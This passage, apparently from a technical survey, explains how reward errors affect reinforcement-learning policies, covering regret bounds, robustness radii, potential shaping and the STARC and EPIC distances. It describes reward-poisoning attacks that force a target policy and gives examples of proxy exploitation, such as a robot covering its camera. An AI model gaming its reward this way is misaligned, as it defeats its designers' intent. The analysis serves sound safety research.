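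The starting point matters, though. Suppose the agent starts at s = 3, moves in steps of length 1, and receives the reward of each point as it arrives. It must then pass through s = 2 to reach s = 1. With γ = 0.9, the trip has a proxy return of −10 + 9 × 0.999 = −1.009, so the agent stays at s = 3 and gives up a true return of 9. The penalty of 10 now underestimates the reward on the optimal route, and the one-sided bound of 10.009 exceeds the loss.

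Langlois distinguishes deciding what to value from deciding how much to value it. The bounds address errors in how much something is valued. They offer little protection when a reward is zero almost everywhere and the designer attaches it to the wrong thing, because moving the reward slightly then changes the reward function by a large amount.

Misplacing the target reduces return much less when the reward changes gradually. If the true reward were 1 − |s − 1|, which falls off with distance from the target at s = 1, moving the target to 0.999 would change the reward by at most 0.001 at any point. The agent would stop at 0.999 and receive a true reward of 0.999 per step instead of 1.

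### Earlier forms of the result

Researchers had proved similar limits well before Langlois, but mostly for errors in estimated values rather than in rewards. Early methods stored the value of every state in a table, but large problems need an approximation, such as a neural network. It was unclear whether a small error in the approximation could make the agent's behaviour arbitrarily bad.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that the return an agent loses by acting on an approximate value function is bounded. They credit the result to a 1987 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and tighten his bound by a factor of γ. In their version for Q-functions, if an agent's estimate is within q of the optimal Q-function everywhere and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most 2q/(1 − γ).

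The proof starts from the state where the agent's loss, L, is greatest. The agent's action has an estimated Q-value at least as high as the optimal action's. Each estimate is off by at most q, so the true Q-value of the agent's action is at most 2q below the optimal action's. From the next state on, the agent can lose at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. Therefore L ≤ 2q + γL, which gives L ≤ 2q/(1 − γ).

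This bound has the same form as the reward bound, but q is an error in return, not in reward. A reward error of ε can change the optimal Q-values by up to ε/(1 − γ). Substituting that for q gives 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is 1.2 in the two-route example, while the reward bound gives 0.12. The result is larger because it counts the same errors more than once. Each Q-value already includes the reward errors of all future steps, and the theorem then allows an error of that full size to affect the agent's choice at every step.

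Singh and Yee also consider rewards that are off by at most α, which adds 2α/(1 − γ) to their bound. Their result assumes that the agent uses the wrong rewards only to look one step ahead and relies on nearly correct values for everything after that. If the agent has planned with the wrong reward throughout, the bound has to come from the direct comparison of returns. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) give this bound, 2ε/(1 − γ), as part of a more general theorem attributed there to Müller (1997).

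In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved what they called the simulation lemma, for an agent that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores. They showed that if the model is accurate enough, every policy has nearly the same return in the model as in the environment. The agent can therefore work out when it has visited a state often enough to rely on its estimates.

The reward part of the argument uses a single path of T steps. If every reward is off by at most α, the average reward is off by at most α and the total by at most Tα. The bounds 2ε and 2ε/(1 − γ) differ for the same reason, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

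The simulation lemma bounds the difference in one policy's value between two models. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the three-bracket split to show that the loss from planning with the wrong model is at most twice the error for a single policy. Their main result is an exact version of the lemma, but the reward part needed no improvement. If a state leads back to itself, with a true reward of 1 and a modelled reward of 1 − ε, the error in its value equals the limit of ε/(1 − γ).

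Small errors in the transition probabilities can change a policy's return much more than small reward errors can. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that no return exceeds 100. A reward error of 0.01 can change a policy's return by at most 1. If the errors in the transition probabilities add up to 0.01 in each state, the usual form of the lemma bounds the change at 49.5, and Lobel and Parr's exact bound is 33.1. The difference arises because a transition error can send the agent to a state where every later reward is different, while a reward error does not change the agent's path under a given policy. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) studies the loss from approximate transition probabilities for both discounted and average costs.

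### When the guarantee is worth little

With γ = 0.999, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 1,000, so an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 2 on the lost return. This may not be a serious loss if the agent can earn rewards at every step, because the available return also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, the best and worst returns can differ by as much as 1/(1 − γ), and the bound is a fraction 2ε of that maximum difference.

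A small error that recurs can outweigh a true reward that arrives only once. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 receives 1 for finishing a task that takes 100 steps, after which the episode ends. The proxy also gives 0.001 for every step the agent spends waiting. Waiting forever has a proxy return of 0.001 / (1 − 0.999) = 1, whereas finishing as soon as possible has a return of about 0.9. An agent that maximizes the proxy return therefore never starts the task and loses all of the true return.

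A lower discount factor reduces the bound but can make it less meaningful. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss of return does not always amount to "near success" in a task. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away is worth only about 0.005 at the start. If a proxy gives 0.0006 per step for staying put, this adds up to 0.006, so the agent stays put. Its regret is only about 0.005, but it never reaches the goal, so its normalised regret is 1.

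Dividing 2ε/(1 − γ) by the range of true returns gives a bound on normalised regret. In the two-route example the bound is 0.12/0.1 = 1.2, which is uninformative because normalised regret never exceeds 1.

A more basic objection is that designers rarely know a uniform limit on the error. In a comment on Langlois's post, Abram Demski calls such limits very unrealistic in many cases. Demski thinks it more plausible that the error is small on average, such as over the plans people might think of, but very large in a few cases where the agent can completely exploit the proxy. An optimising agent may well seek out those cases.

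A cleaning robot might receive a reward of 1 for each step on which its camera sees no dirt. This proxy may be correct in every ordinary state of the room, but if the robot can cover its camera, it gets the full reward in a filthy room. That one possibility makes the uniform error 1, so the bound is 2/(1 − γ), twice the largest return the robot could collect.

John Wentworth, quoted in *satchlj's shortform*, sums up this problem by saying that Goodhart's law "is about generalization, not approximation". He argues that in the standard real-world examples, the proxy is not even approximately correct outside a certain range of situations. The theorem still holds, but its condition becomes hard to verify because the agent may reach situations where nobody has compared the proxy with the true reward.

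Another commenter on Langlois's post says that the result assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversary, and so covers only "regressional" Goodhart effects, in which the proxy equals the goal plus noise. The commenter is right about the model, since the derivation uses the same occupancy measures for both rewards, but the restriction to noise is too strong. The proof doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so the regret can't exceed 2ε/(1 − γ) even if an adversary chooses every error, as long as each stays within ε. However, an adversary who can tamper with the reward has little reason to stay within that limit.

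Even a harmless error can be unbounded. If the cost of a queue is proportional to its length and the designer gets the cost per person wrong by 1 per cent, the error grows without limit as the queue gets longer. Bozkurt and colleagues handle unbounded costs with a weighted distance, which can give less weight to errors in states with very large costs. They still obtain a bound on the loss, but it depends on choosing weights that suit the problem.

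## When the optimal policy cannot change

A bound on regret limits how much return an agent can lose because of a reward error, but the agent's behaviour may still change completely within that limit. The optimal policy stays the same exactly when the proxy reward satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities.

### Cones of rewards

Take a deterministic policy π, and let Q^π(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The policy is optimal in every state if no single departure from it pays:

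Q^π(s,π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s,a) for every state s and action a

It is enough to check that no single change of action, followed by a return to π, improves on π. The value function of a policy that passes this test satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function. For a fixed π, each Q-value in the test is a sum of rewards weighted by expected discounted visits, so each inequality is linear in the reward.

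In the two-route example, let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for turning left and right, and r₃ and r₄ the rewards for each later step in the left and right loops. Going left is optimal if

r₁ + 9r₃ ≥ r₂ + 9r₄

With the true rewards, the two sides are 10 and 9.9.

Each inequality divides the space of reward functions along a flat surface through the zero reward. The policy's region of optimality is the set of rewards that satisfy every inequality. This region is a convex cone with its tip at zero, so multiplying a reward in it by a positive number, or adding two of its rewards together, gives another reward in the region.

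Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised these regions for a different purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, so they wanted to know every reward that could explain a given policy. Their condition covers rewards that depend only on the state, as Skalse points out in a doctoral thesis from 2025. The immediate reward is then the same for every action and cancels from both sides of the inequality. What remains, in the derivation given by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, is that the policy's action must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does. In matrix form,

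(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy π, P_a holds those for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π, and the inequality applies to every entry. At the fork, it requires only that the left loop's reward be at least as high as the right loop's.

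Another set of slides, IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares the policy with every other policy instead. With fifty states and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ − 1 others, whereas Ng and Russell's condition has only fifty inequalities that matter. Those fifty are enough because a corner of the policy polytope is the highest in a given direction if none of the edges leaving it goes uphill. When the agent may start in any state, each edge leads to a policy that differs from the current one in a single state, so there are fifty edges to check.

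Every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and n states with k actions each allow only kⁿ such policies, so at most kⁿ cones cover all possible rewards. When the agent may start in any state, cones overlap only along their borders, where policies tie. In the two-route example, the cones are two half-spaces that meet where r₁ + 9r₃ equals r₂ + 9r₄. All the cones contain the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, so near zero even a tiny change in the reward can cross from one cone into another. This is why 0.001·R and −0.001·R can be so close together yet rank the routes in opposite orders.

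### How far a reward is from the border

The action gap gives a quick estimate of the robustness radius. Let g be the smallest difference in optimal Q-value between the best and the second-best action in any state. A uniform error of ε moves every optimal Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the gap shrinks by at most twice that. The gap stays positive, and the policy stays the same, as long as

ε < (1 − γ)g/2

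*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger version for Q-learning, which updates an estimate of the Q-function after each step. The error may change from step to step and even depend on what the agent has learned so far. If it always stays below this threshold, the agent eventually settles on the correct policy, provided it keeps trying every action and reduces its learning rate in the standard way.

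Zhang and colleagues also give an error size large enough to change the policy. Like Xu's construction at a tie, theirs starts from the desired Q-function and works backwards to the reward. In the state with the smallest gap, g, it lowers the best action's Q-value by slightly more than g/2 and raises the second-best action's by the same amount. As in Xu's construction, no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ) times the largest change in a Q-value, so some error just above (1 + γ)g/2 can always change the policy.

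A simpler change lowers this figure to g/2. We add slightly more than g to the reward of the second-best action in that state. The old policy never takes that action there, so the policy's value stays the same, but the action is now better than the one the policy takes. We then subtract half the added amount from every reward, which affects all policies equally. No reward has now moved by more than about g/2.

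In the two-route example, g = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. No error below 0.005 can change the route. One construction changes it with an error just above 0.095, and the simpler construction does so with an error just above 0.05. The exact radius is 0.005, because lowering every reward on the left by 0.005 and raising every reward on the right by the same amount makes both routes yield 0.995 per step.

The action gap alone does not determine where the radius falls between these bounds. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and chooses at every step between rewards of 1.00 and 0.90. The action gap is again 0.1, since a single wrong choice loses 0.1 and does not affect later rewards. But the two rewards become equal only when each has moved by 0.05, so the radius is ten times as large as at the fork. An error at the fork recurs at every later step of the chosen route, whereas here it affects the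 comparison once.

### Computing the exact radius

Linear programming finds the exact radius from the inequalities that define the cone. For a state s and a rival action a, let d be the list of differences between two sets of discounted visits: those of an agent that follows the optimal policy from s, and those of an agent that takes a once and follows the policy afterwards. The optimal action's lead is then d · R. The program looks for the smallest ε for which errors e, none larger than ε, can remove this lead:

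minimise ε subject to d · (R + e) ≤ 0 and −ε ≤ e ≤ ε in every entry

For plain uniform errors, the solution can be calculated without software. The worst error lowers each reward that the optimal policy collects more often and raises each reward that its rival collects more often. This reduces the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute values in d. The distance to this rival is the lead divided by that sum, and the robustness radius is the smallest such distance over all states and rival actions.

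The sum depends on how long the two courses of action stay apart. With γ = 0.9 and a lead of 0.1, it gives:

| The two options differ for | Sum of differences in visits | Distance to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| one step | 2 | 0.05 |
| five steps, then rejoin | 8.2 | 0.012 |
| all later steps | 20 | 0.005 |

The action that trails the optimal one by the least is therefore not always the easiest for a reward error to make optimal. A rival that trails by 0.2 but leads to a permanently different route is at a distance of 0.01, closer than one that trails by 0.1 and changes the route for only a single step.

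The program becomes more useful when the designer knows something about the errors. Some rewards may be exactly right, or several may depend on the same uncertain number. Each such fact adds a linear constraint. In a common case, the reward has one uncertain weight, w. Suppose a machine can run forever at fast, medium or slow speed, with rewards per step of 3 − 2w, 2.2 − w and 1, where w is the weight on wear. Fast is best when w is below 0.8, medium when w is between 0.8 and 1.2, and slow when w is above 1.2.

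If the designer chose w = 1, the weight can be wrong by almost 20 per cent in either direction without changing the optimal policy. Such an error moves the reward for running fast by almost 0.4, although the robustness radius at w = 1 is only 0.1. The radius is smaller because it allows for the worst combination of errors, while changing one weight moves the reward along a single line through the cone. Operations researchers call this kind of calculation sensitivity analysis or ranging, and use it to find the interval over which a solution remains optimal. As w changes, the best return is the maximum of finitely many straight lines, so it is convex and piecewise linear, and the policy changes only at the kinks.

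Much of the classical work on uncertain models is instead about how much the value can change. In *Sensitivity Analysis of POMDP Value Functions*, Ross, Izadi and colleagues review earlier findings that small noise in the transition probabilities leaves the value function nearly optimal in Markov processes, MDPs and semi-MDPs (where actions can take different lengths of time). They extend the analysis to agents that cannot observe the state directly and obtain the same limit of 2ε/(1 − γ) on the loss from a reward error.

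Distances between rewards and policies are sometimes harder to compute than this. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to a reward function that makes every nearly optimal policy avoid certain forbidden actions. If only one policy is acceptable, and every policy visits every state, an efficient method exists. With a whole set of acceptable policies, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Even finding a reasonably good approximation is hard. The set may contain exponentially many policies, and the search would have to consider how to reach each of them. Finding the nearest border of the current cone is easier because it takes only one simple calculation for each state and rival action.

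### When only a few states have small gaps

In a large problem, the radius may be too small to be useful. If the smallest gap among a thousand states is 0.00001, the gap condition with γ = 0.9 guarantees an unchanged policy only for errors below half a millionth. One near-tie in an unimportant state is enough to make the radius this small, even if the best action leads by a wide margin in every other state.

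Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, considers the whole distribution of gaps instead of the smallest one. Farahmand started from the observation that agents often perform almost optimally while their estimated Q-values are still far from correct. In a state with two actions, an agent that follows its estimates picks the right action whenever their error is less than half the gap. Reducing the error further has no benefit in that state. If the gap is tiny, the agent may pick the wrong action, but it loses little value by doing so.

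To turn this into a bound, Farahmand assumes that small gaps are uncommon. For every t > 0, the probability of being in a state with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants and the probabilities come from the long-run behaviour of the optimal policy. Suppose no estimated Q-value is off by more than q. A wrong choice is possible only where the gap is at most 2q, so it costs at most 2q, and such states have a probability of at most c(2q)^ζ. Multiplying the two gives

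loss ≤ C · c · (2q)^(1+ζ)

With ζ = 0, the bound on the loss is proportional to the error, as in the older bounds. With ζ = 1, halving the error reduces the bound to a quarter. Exact ties do not count against the condition, since the tied actions are equally good.

Farahmand illustrates the effect with an agent that walks along a chain of 500 states with random disturbances and γ = 0.95. After k steps of a standard planning method, the largest error in the estimated values had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^k, and the loss roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). After fifty steps, these factors are about 8 per cent and 0.9 per cent.

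The same reasoning applies to reward errors, with ε/(1 − γ) in place of q. However, the theorem covers only problems with two actions, and the factor C can be very large. C measures how much more often the agent's policy visits some states than the optimal policy does. A proxy that sends the agent to states the optimal policy never visits can make C infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing, however large the gaps are along the optimal route.

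### Changes that are harmless at any size

Some changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone no matter how large they are. The best known is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

All terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In each state s, the optimal Q-values for all actions fall by Φ(s), so the action gaps do not change.

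In the two-route example, if the right loop has a potential of 100 and the other states have a potential of 0, turning right earns an extra 0.9 × 100 = 90, and every later step in the right loop loses 100 − 90 = 10. The rewards on that route become 90.99 and then −9.01 forever, and their discounted sum is still 90.99 − 9 × 9.01 = 9.9. The agent still goes left, even though the uniform error is 90, or 18,000 times the robustness radius.

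The cancellation does not involve the transition probabilities, so potential shaping is safe in every environment. It does require the agent to plan with the same discount factor the designer used to compute the additions. If the agent uses γ = 0.8 and the designer used 0.9, going right brings a net bonus of 90 − 4 × 10 = 50 and the agent takes the wrong route. In tasks that end, the potential of the final state is left over at the end of the sum, so it must be the same for all final states, usually zero, and the designer must count it as zero from then on.

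Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and it multiplies the action gap by the same number. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps to protect against interference, but multiplying all rewards by 1,000 helps only if the errors do not grow by the same factor. In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, adding a positive b may lead the agent to delay reaching it, because each extra step earns b.

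Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any reward change other than potential shaping and positive linear transformation may produce a suboptimal policy.

Many more changes to the reward are harmless once the transition probabilities are known. Suppose a gamble leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases. Changing the rewards to 2 and 0 keeps the average the same, so no Q-value changes. But if the state with reward 2 becomes 60 per cent likely, the average rises to 1.2 and the gamble may become more attractive than it should be. Redistributing reward over next states is therefore safe only for the probabilities the designer used. This is also true of the wider class of changes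 that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterise, such as lowering the reward for a suboptimal action from 0.99 to −1,000 per step on the right-hand route.

| Change | Keeps the optimal policy | Keeps the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | with any transition probabilities | yes |
| Multiplying by a positive number | with any transition probabilities | yes |
| Redistribution with the same average | only with the given probabilities | yes, with those probabilities |
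| Lowering the reward for a suboptimal action | only with the given probabilities | not in general |

Uniform error counts all of these harmless reward changes as errors, so distance measures such as STARC ignore the ones that also preserve the ranking of policies.

### When a particular policy is out of reach

An error large enough to change the optimal policy may still be too small to make a specific other policy optimal. To do that, it must overturn the optimal action in every state where the two policies differ, including the state where that action has its largest lead in value. Zhang and colleagues show that errors below (1 − γ)/2 times that lead cannot do this. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the alternative policy differs from the optimal one in two states, where its actions trail by 0.1 and 2. An error just above 0.005 might reverse the choice in the first state, but no error below 0.1 can make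 the whole alternative optimal. Above a higher threshold, Δ₃, some error can always make it optimal. Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest lead, or 1.9 here.

These thresholds limit the size of each error. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) limits the total instead. In its setting, an agent learns over T episodes while an attacker alters its rewards to make it follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. The sum of the alterations must grow more slowly than T, so the average per episode must shrink towards zero.

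They study linear MDPs, in which a list of d features describes each state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a list of weights θ, and the transition probabilities are linear in the features too. An ordinary table of rewards is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. For a given target policy, they solve a convex quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software handles efficiently. It searches for altered weights that give the target policy the largest possible lead ε over other actions, under these conditions:

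- In every state the target policy visits, its action has a Q-value at least ε above that of any other action.
- The rewards for the target policy's own actions in those states stay the same.
- The length of the altered list of weights is at most √d.

If the largest achievable lead, ε*, is positive, alterations of limited total size can make the agent follow the target. The condition on the target's own rewards limits the total because alterations then occur only when the agent departs from the target, and an agent whose average regret goes to zero departs less and less often. If ε* is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the problem intrinsically robust against that target.

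Shared features can prevent a policy from ever being the only optimal one. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Whatever the weights, the reward for the mixed action is the average of the other two, so it can tie with them but never beat both. Its ε* is therefore zero. The rewards that these features can express meet the mixed action's cone only on its boundary. If each action had its own separate reward, the mixed action could be the only optimal one.

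Limits on the rewards can have the same effect without shared features. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi et al., 2022) gives an example with two states, two steps and two actions, staying in the current state or switching to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in one state and 0.6 in the other, and switching earns 1 in both. The target policy always stays. All rewards must remain between 0 and 1, and the rewards for staying are fixed.

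From the poorer state, the target policy stays twice and earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Switching once and then staying earns 0.6 even if the reward for switching falls to zero. The target therefore trails by at least 0.1, which matches the ε* of −0.1 that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report for this example. This result depends on the ban on altering the target's own rewards. Raising the reward for staying in the poorer state to 0.31 and cutting the reward for switching to zero would make the target optimal.

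A problem counts as attackable if limited alterations succeed against every learner whose average regret vanishes. To prove the theorem's negative half, that a problem is robust, it is therefore enough to find one such learner that resists. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs, and does not show that every learning algorithm would resist.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect their program to the threshold of Zhang and colleagues by limiting each change in reward to Δ instead of limiting the weights. They state that ε* is then 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which is positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δ₃. The earlier construction guarantees a lead of this size, but the largest possible lead may be much greater. In the two-route example with the right-hand route as the target, Δ₃ is 0.095. With Δ = 0.1, the formula gives a lead of about 0.005, but lowering every reward on the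 left by 0.1 and raising every reward on the right by 0.1 gives a lead of 1.9. Below the threshold the formula is negative, although an error of 0.006 is already enough to make the agent go right. Exceeding Δ₃ is therefore sufficient but not necessary to make the target optimal.

The program's classification also depends on how well the linear model fits. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested it on learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. Of the instances it classed as robust, 7 to 12 per cent still ended with the target behaviour. In a separate test on randomly generated linear MDPs, they added noise to the reward weights and checked whether ε* kept its sign. At the highest noise level, the sign stayed the same in at least 98 per cent of cases where ε* had been clearly positive or negative, but in only 60 per cent where it had been within 0.1 of zero.

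## Measuring reward error so that a small distance means a small loss

Comparing two reward tables entry by entry can overstate or understate how much their differences affect the choice of policy. Potential shaping can change an entry by 90 without affecting any decision, while 0.001·R and −0.001·R are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders. The Euclidean (L2) distance, the square root of the summed squared errors, fails on these examples, as does the uniform error.

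Engineers often judge a proxy in other ways, such as comparing it with the true reward on a test set. But optimisation can then take the agent into situations the test set doesn't contain. Engineers may also train a policy on the proxy and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this check can make a correct proxy look bad because training failed to optimise it, or a wrong one look good because its errors don't show in the test environment. For example, suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

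### Standardise the rewards, then compare them

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics. Each metric removes the harmless differences between two rewards, puts both on the same scale, and then measures how far apart they are.

The harmless differences are potential shaping and the redistribution of reward over next states. A canonicalisation function removes them by mapping all rewards that differ only in these ways to the same representative. The easiest one to compute is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It uses a fixed policy π, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for both rewards:

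c(R)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) − V^π(s)

Here R(s,a) is the reward averaged over next states, and V^π(s) is the return from following π from state s onwards. The first two terms add up to Q^π(s,a), so VAL replaces each reward with the advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). The advantage measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers Q^π(s,a) and V^π(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change. Averaging over next states removes any redistribution.

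In the two-route example, let π choose left or right with equal probability. The left route is worth 10 and the right 9.9, so the fork is worth 9.95 under π, and the advantages are 0.05 for left and −0.05 for right. Inside the loops there is no choice of action, so the advantage is zero. The faulty proxy, with rewards of 0.994 on the left and 0.996 on the right, gives advantages of −0.01 for left and 0.01 for right.

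To remove differences in scale, we divide each list of advantages by its size. One measure of size is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.1 for the true reward and 0.02 for the proxy. The lists become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Last, we measure the distance between them, again with the L1 norm, and get 2, the largest possible value. If every advantage is zero, all policies have the same return and we leave the list unchanged.

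| True reward per step | Proxy reward per step | True advantages | Proxy advantages | Distance | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.99 | 0.994, 0.996 | 0.05, −0.05 | −0.01, 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.00, 0.99 | the same, shaped by 100 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00, 0.99, 0 | 0.994, 0.996, 0 | 3.37, 3.27, −6.63 | 3.31, 3.33, −6.63 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

Adding a third loop that has no reward cuts the distance from 2 to 0.009, much as it cuts the normalised regret. The uniform error stays at 0.006.

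A STARC metric may use another canonicalisation function or other norms, including the range of returns, max J − min J. These choices affect the size of the distance, but whatever the choice, two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. Since different rewards can be at distance zero, a STARC metric is a pseudometric.

### Bounds in both directions

Regret, as used so far, compares only the two optimal policies. The STARC theorems cover any change of policy that the proxy would count as an improvement, or at least as no loss. Write R for the true reward, R̂ for the proxy, and J and Ĵ for their returns. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

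J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) and

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards that each give every policy the same return. Now let W be the largest normalised regret over all pairs with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁). Soundness and completeness together mean that

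L · d ≤ W ≤ U · d

A small distance is therefore sufficient for a low worst-case regret, and also necessary for it.

With three loops, W is slightly larger than the normalised regret of 0.01 in the table. A policy that takes the right loop with probability 99.8 per cent, and otherwise the loop without reward, has about the same proxy return as always going left, but its true return is 0.12 lower, so W is 0.012.

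Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC metrics are sound and complete. The soundness proof extends the argument behind the uniform bound. If two standardised rewards are a distance d apart, any policy's returns under them differ by at most Kd, for some constant K. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return therefore lowers the standardised true return by at most 2Kd. To convert this loss back to the original scale, we multiply it by the size of the canonicalised reward, which is at most a constant times max J − min J.

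The proof of completeness uses the polytope of occupancy measures. If two standardised rewards differ, they point in different directions. The polytope contains a small ball in which policies can vary in every available direction, so the ball contains two policies with equal proxy returns but different true returns. The difference grows with the angle between the rewards. This angle is also the basis for a rule on when to stop training.

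Multiples of the same W bound every sound and complete distance above and below, so any other such distance must agree with the STARC metrics up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve on STARC metrics substantially.

But the constants depend on the environment and can be far apart. Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stops. It starts in state A with probability 0.999 and in state B with probability 0.001. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. A proxy that swaps the two rewards in only one state is at an L1 distance of 1 from the true reward, whichever state it is, because VAL weights both states equally. But W is 0.002 for the swap in B and 1 for the swap in A. In this environment L is at most 0.002 and U is at least 1, so two metrics that agree up to constants could differ by a factor of hundreds.

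If we normalise by the range of returns and use the largest difference between entries as the distance, the proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ), the factor from the uniform bound. In the three-loop example this distance is about 0.0073, so the bound guarantees a normalised regret of at most 0.15, while the true worst case is 0.012. The bound assumes that the largest difference recurs at every step, whereas here the agent meets it only once, at the fork.

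### Two earlier distances

Gleave and colleagues had already proposed a distance called EPIC, for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison". They believed it was the first way to compare reward functions numerically without training a policy. EPIC also removes potential shaping, but it uses no information about the environment. It works with rewards R(s,a,s′) that may depend on the next state, and replaces each one with

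R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. If shaping raises the potential of s, the reward for leaving s falls, but so does the average reward for leaving s in the third term. That term has a minus sign, so the changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, over a chosen distribution of transitions, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

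Leaving out the environment has a purpose. The reward for a transition that is impossible today may matter after deployment somewhere else, as in the example where outcome A becomes unreachable. Gleave and colleagues prove that, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor,

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the L2 size of the true reward. K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. Under even coverage it can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, that makes K up to 4,096 and the factor in front of ‖R‖₂D up to 1.3 million.

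This bound does not establish soundness, even though Skalse and colleagues extend it from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. It contains ‖R‖₂ where soundness requires max J − min J, and ‖R‖₂ can be very large even when max J − min J is tiny. This can happen because EPIC does not average over next states, so ‖R‖₂ can include rewards that make no difference to any policy in the given environment.

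Suppose that, with shaping removed, the true reward is x + u and the proxy is x − u. Only u affects which policies are better, perhaps because x rewards only transitions that never happen, such as a jump from one loop to the other. If x is 100 times as large as u and uncorrelated with it, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.01. Yet they rank all policies in opposite orders, so the normalised regret is 1. The bound still holds because ‖R‖₂ is about 100 times the size of u, so multiplying it by 0.01 gives about the size of u. Making x larger brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero without improving the agent's behaviour.

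EPIC isn't complete either. For example, suppose two reward functions reward only one action in one state. The first pays 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.01 if it moves to one particular other state. The second swaps the two amounts. Their EPIC distance is positive, even though they rank policies identically in every environment, by how often the policies take that action where it can lead to either of the two states.

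Gleave and colleagues observe that no single distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the agent's actions do not affect the next state and rewards depend only on states, all policies have the same return, so no proxy can cause a loss. STARC metrics avoid this problem because each is specific to one environment, and in an environment like this one they assign distance zero to any two state-only rewards. A small STARC distance in a training environment therefore does not guarantee a small loss in another, and the distance has to be recomputed there.

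Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected to EPIC for a practical reason. A learned reward is reliable only on the kind of data used to train it, and EPIC also evaluates it on transitions that never occur. Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), draws the next states from the environment's own transition probabilities:

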